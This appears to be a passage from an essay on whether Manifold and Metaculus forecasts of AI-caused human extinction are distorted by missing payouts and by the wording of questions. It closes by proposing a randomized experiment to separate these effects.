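### What Manifold's prices suggest

Traders who cared only about mana would push extinction prices close to zero, but they haven't. Accrue listed a June 2026 price of 14% for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, which is many times the Metaculus figures. However, few people have a reason to correct that price because the payout is so far away.

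The LessWrong comparison found prices of 12% or 13% on four Manifold markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. It seems more likely that traders were trading on a general feeling about AI and extinction, without much regard for the date, than that they saw almost no danger from AI in the 90 years after 2060.

The downward pull should be strongest for near deadlines, but Manifold's price for one such deadline was high. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported a Manifold price of 5% for AI wiping out humanity before 2030, while the AI models questioned in September 2026 gave 0.47% for a far milder event, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. More than a year of news separates the two figures, but that news would have to be very reassuring to explain a tenfold difference.

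Two Manifold markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 also provide something close to a natural experiment. Yudkowsky created the second one, which is cancelled at the start of 2027, so traders can't guarantee a profit by holding No until it pays out. It stood at 13% when Martin Randall's ordinary version stood at 5%, so the odds of extinction were nearly three times as high in the market without the safe payout.

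This is the clearest sign of a reward effect in the published figures, but people who share Yudkowsky's fears about AI may be more likely to find his market, a possibility mentioned in the post. In a fairer test, the same person would create both versions and the site would show each to a random half of its users.

Manifold has at least one related market where winners can expect to be alive when it resolves. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves based on the median answer in the next survey of AI experts. In May 2026, traders gave a 69% chance that the median would be above 5%. They have a normal incentive to be accurate, but they are forecasting the experts' answer rather than the risk itself.

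### Tiny probabilities and the wording of questions

Forecasters get very little practice with probabilities as low as 1%. Suppose someone answers 100 ordinary questions with 1% each. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 74%. Seeing none of them happen would be unsurprising in either case, so even a conscientious forecaster could be wrong by a factor of three for years without finding out.

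The format of the question can matter far more. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The second figure is around 750,000 times smaller. The rewards were the same for both groups, and neither group could have had much evidence that the other lacked.

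One explanation is that people associate percentages with events like elections, where most probabilities lie between 5% and 95%, and associate long odds with lotteries. The examples shown to respondents may also matter. One commenter in the online discussion of the result suspected that a list of very rare events had lowered the answers given in odds, and proposed swapping the lists so that people answering in odds would see coin flips and dice.

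An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect would be large. Metaculus collects forecasts as percentages, and if that format raised estimates only tenfold, forecasters who gave extinction a 1% chance would have given odds equivalent to 0.1%. The bias would then be upward.

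Surveys that offer no rewards also produce contradictory answers, so contradictions among Metaculus questions are weak evidence of a problem with rewards. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the question about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI got a lower answer than the question limited to cases where humans fail to control AI, even though the first question includes those cases.

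Forecasters may also be honestly wrong about AI. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

Misjudging the pace of AI progress could greatly affect estimates of risk. The 2026 expert panel put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If forecasters expected slow progress and it turned out to be rapid, their estimates would have been too low by a factor of five, even if nobody had gamed the question. The error would appear in both paid and unpaid forecasts, so comparing a platform with a survey would not detect it.

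### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher can recreate the missing reward with questions about rare but ordinary events, such as a very large earthquake in the next three months. The researcher randomly assigns forecasters to three groups. The first group is paid under a proper scoring rule. The second is paid the same way, but receives nothing if the event happens. The third receives a flat fee.

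In the group with canceled payments, forecasters gain as little from a Yes as they would from extinction, but everyone is alive afterward to compare the forecasts with the results. If the average forecast were 10% in the normal group and 5.3% in the canceled group, that would mean forecasters care equally about payment and accuracy. If both groups averaged 10%, the worry about gaming would have little practical importance. The flat-fee group would show how much less effort forecasters make when their reward doesn't depend on their answers.

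The same people could then forecast extinction by a near date, with half receiving points for their forecasts and half receiving none. Asking a random half of each group for odds instead of percentages would also measure the effect of format. The site would have to accept numbers well below 0.1%, or many of the changes would not show up in the data.

The experiment would not need to be very large. If forecasters disagree as widely as they do on the 2100 question, about 330 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the odds. Thirty per group would be enough to detect a tenfold cut. Karger and colleagues' 2021 experiment, with 1,284 participants in three groups, was large enough to detect either effect.

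That study is the nearest precedent because it assigned reward schemes at random, but every participant could expect to collect their reward regardless of the oil price. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on better ways to ask about low probabilities, but that work addresses the effect of question format, not of missing rewards. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly removes the reward for one outcome and measures the effect on forecasts of that outcome.
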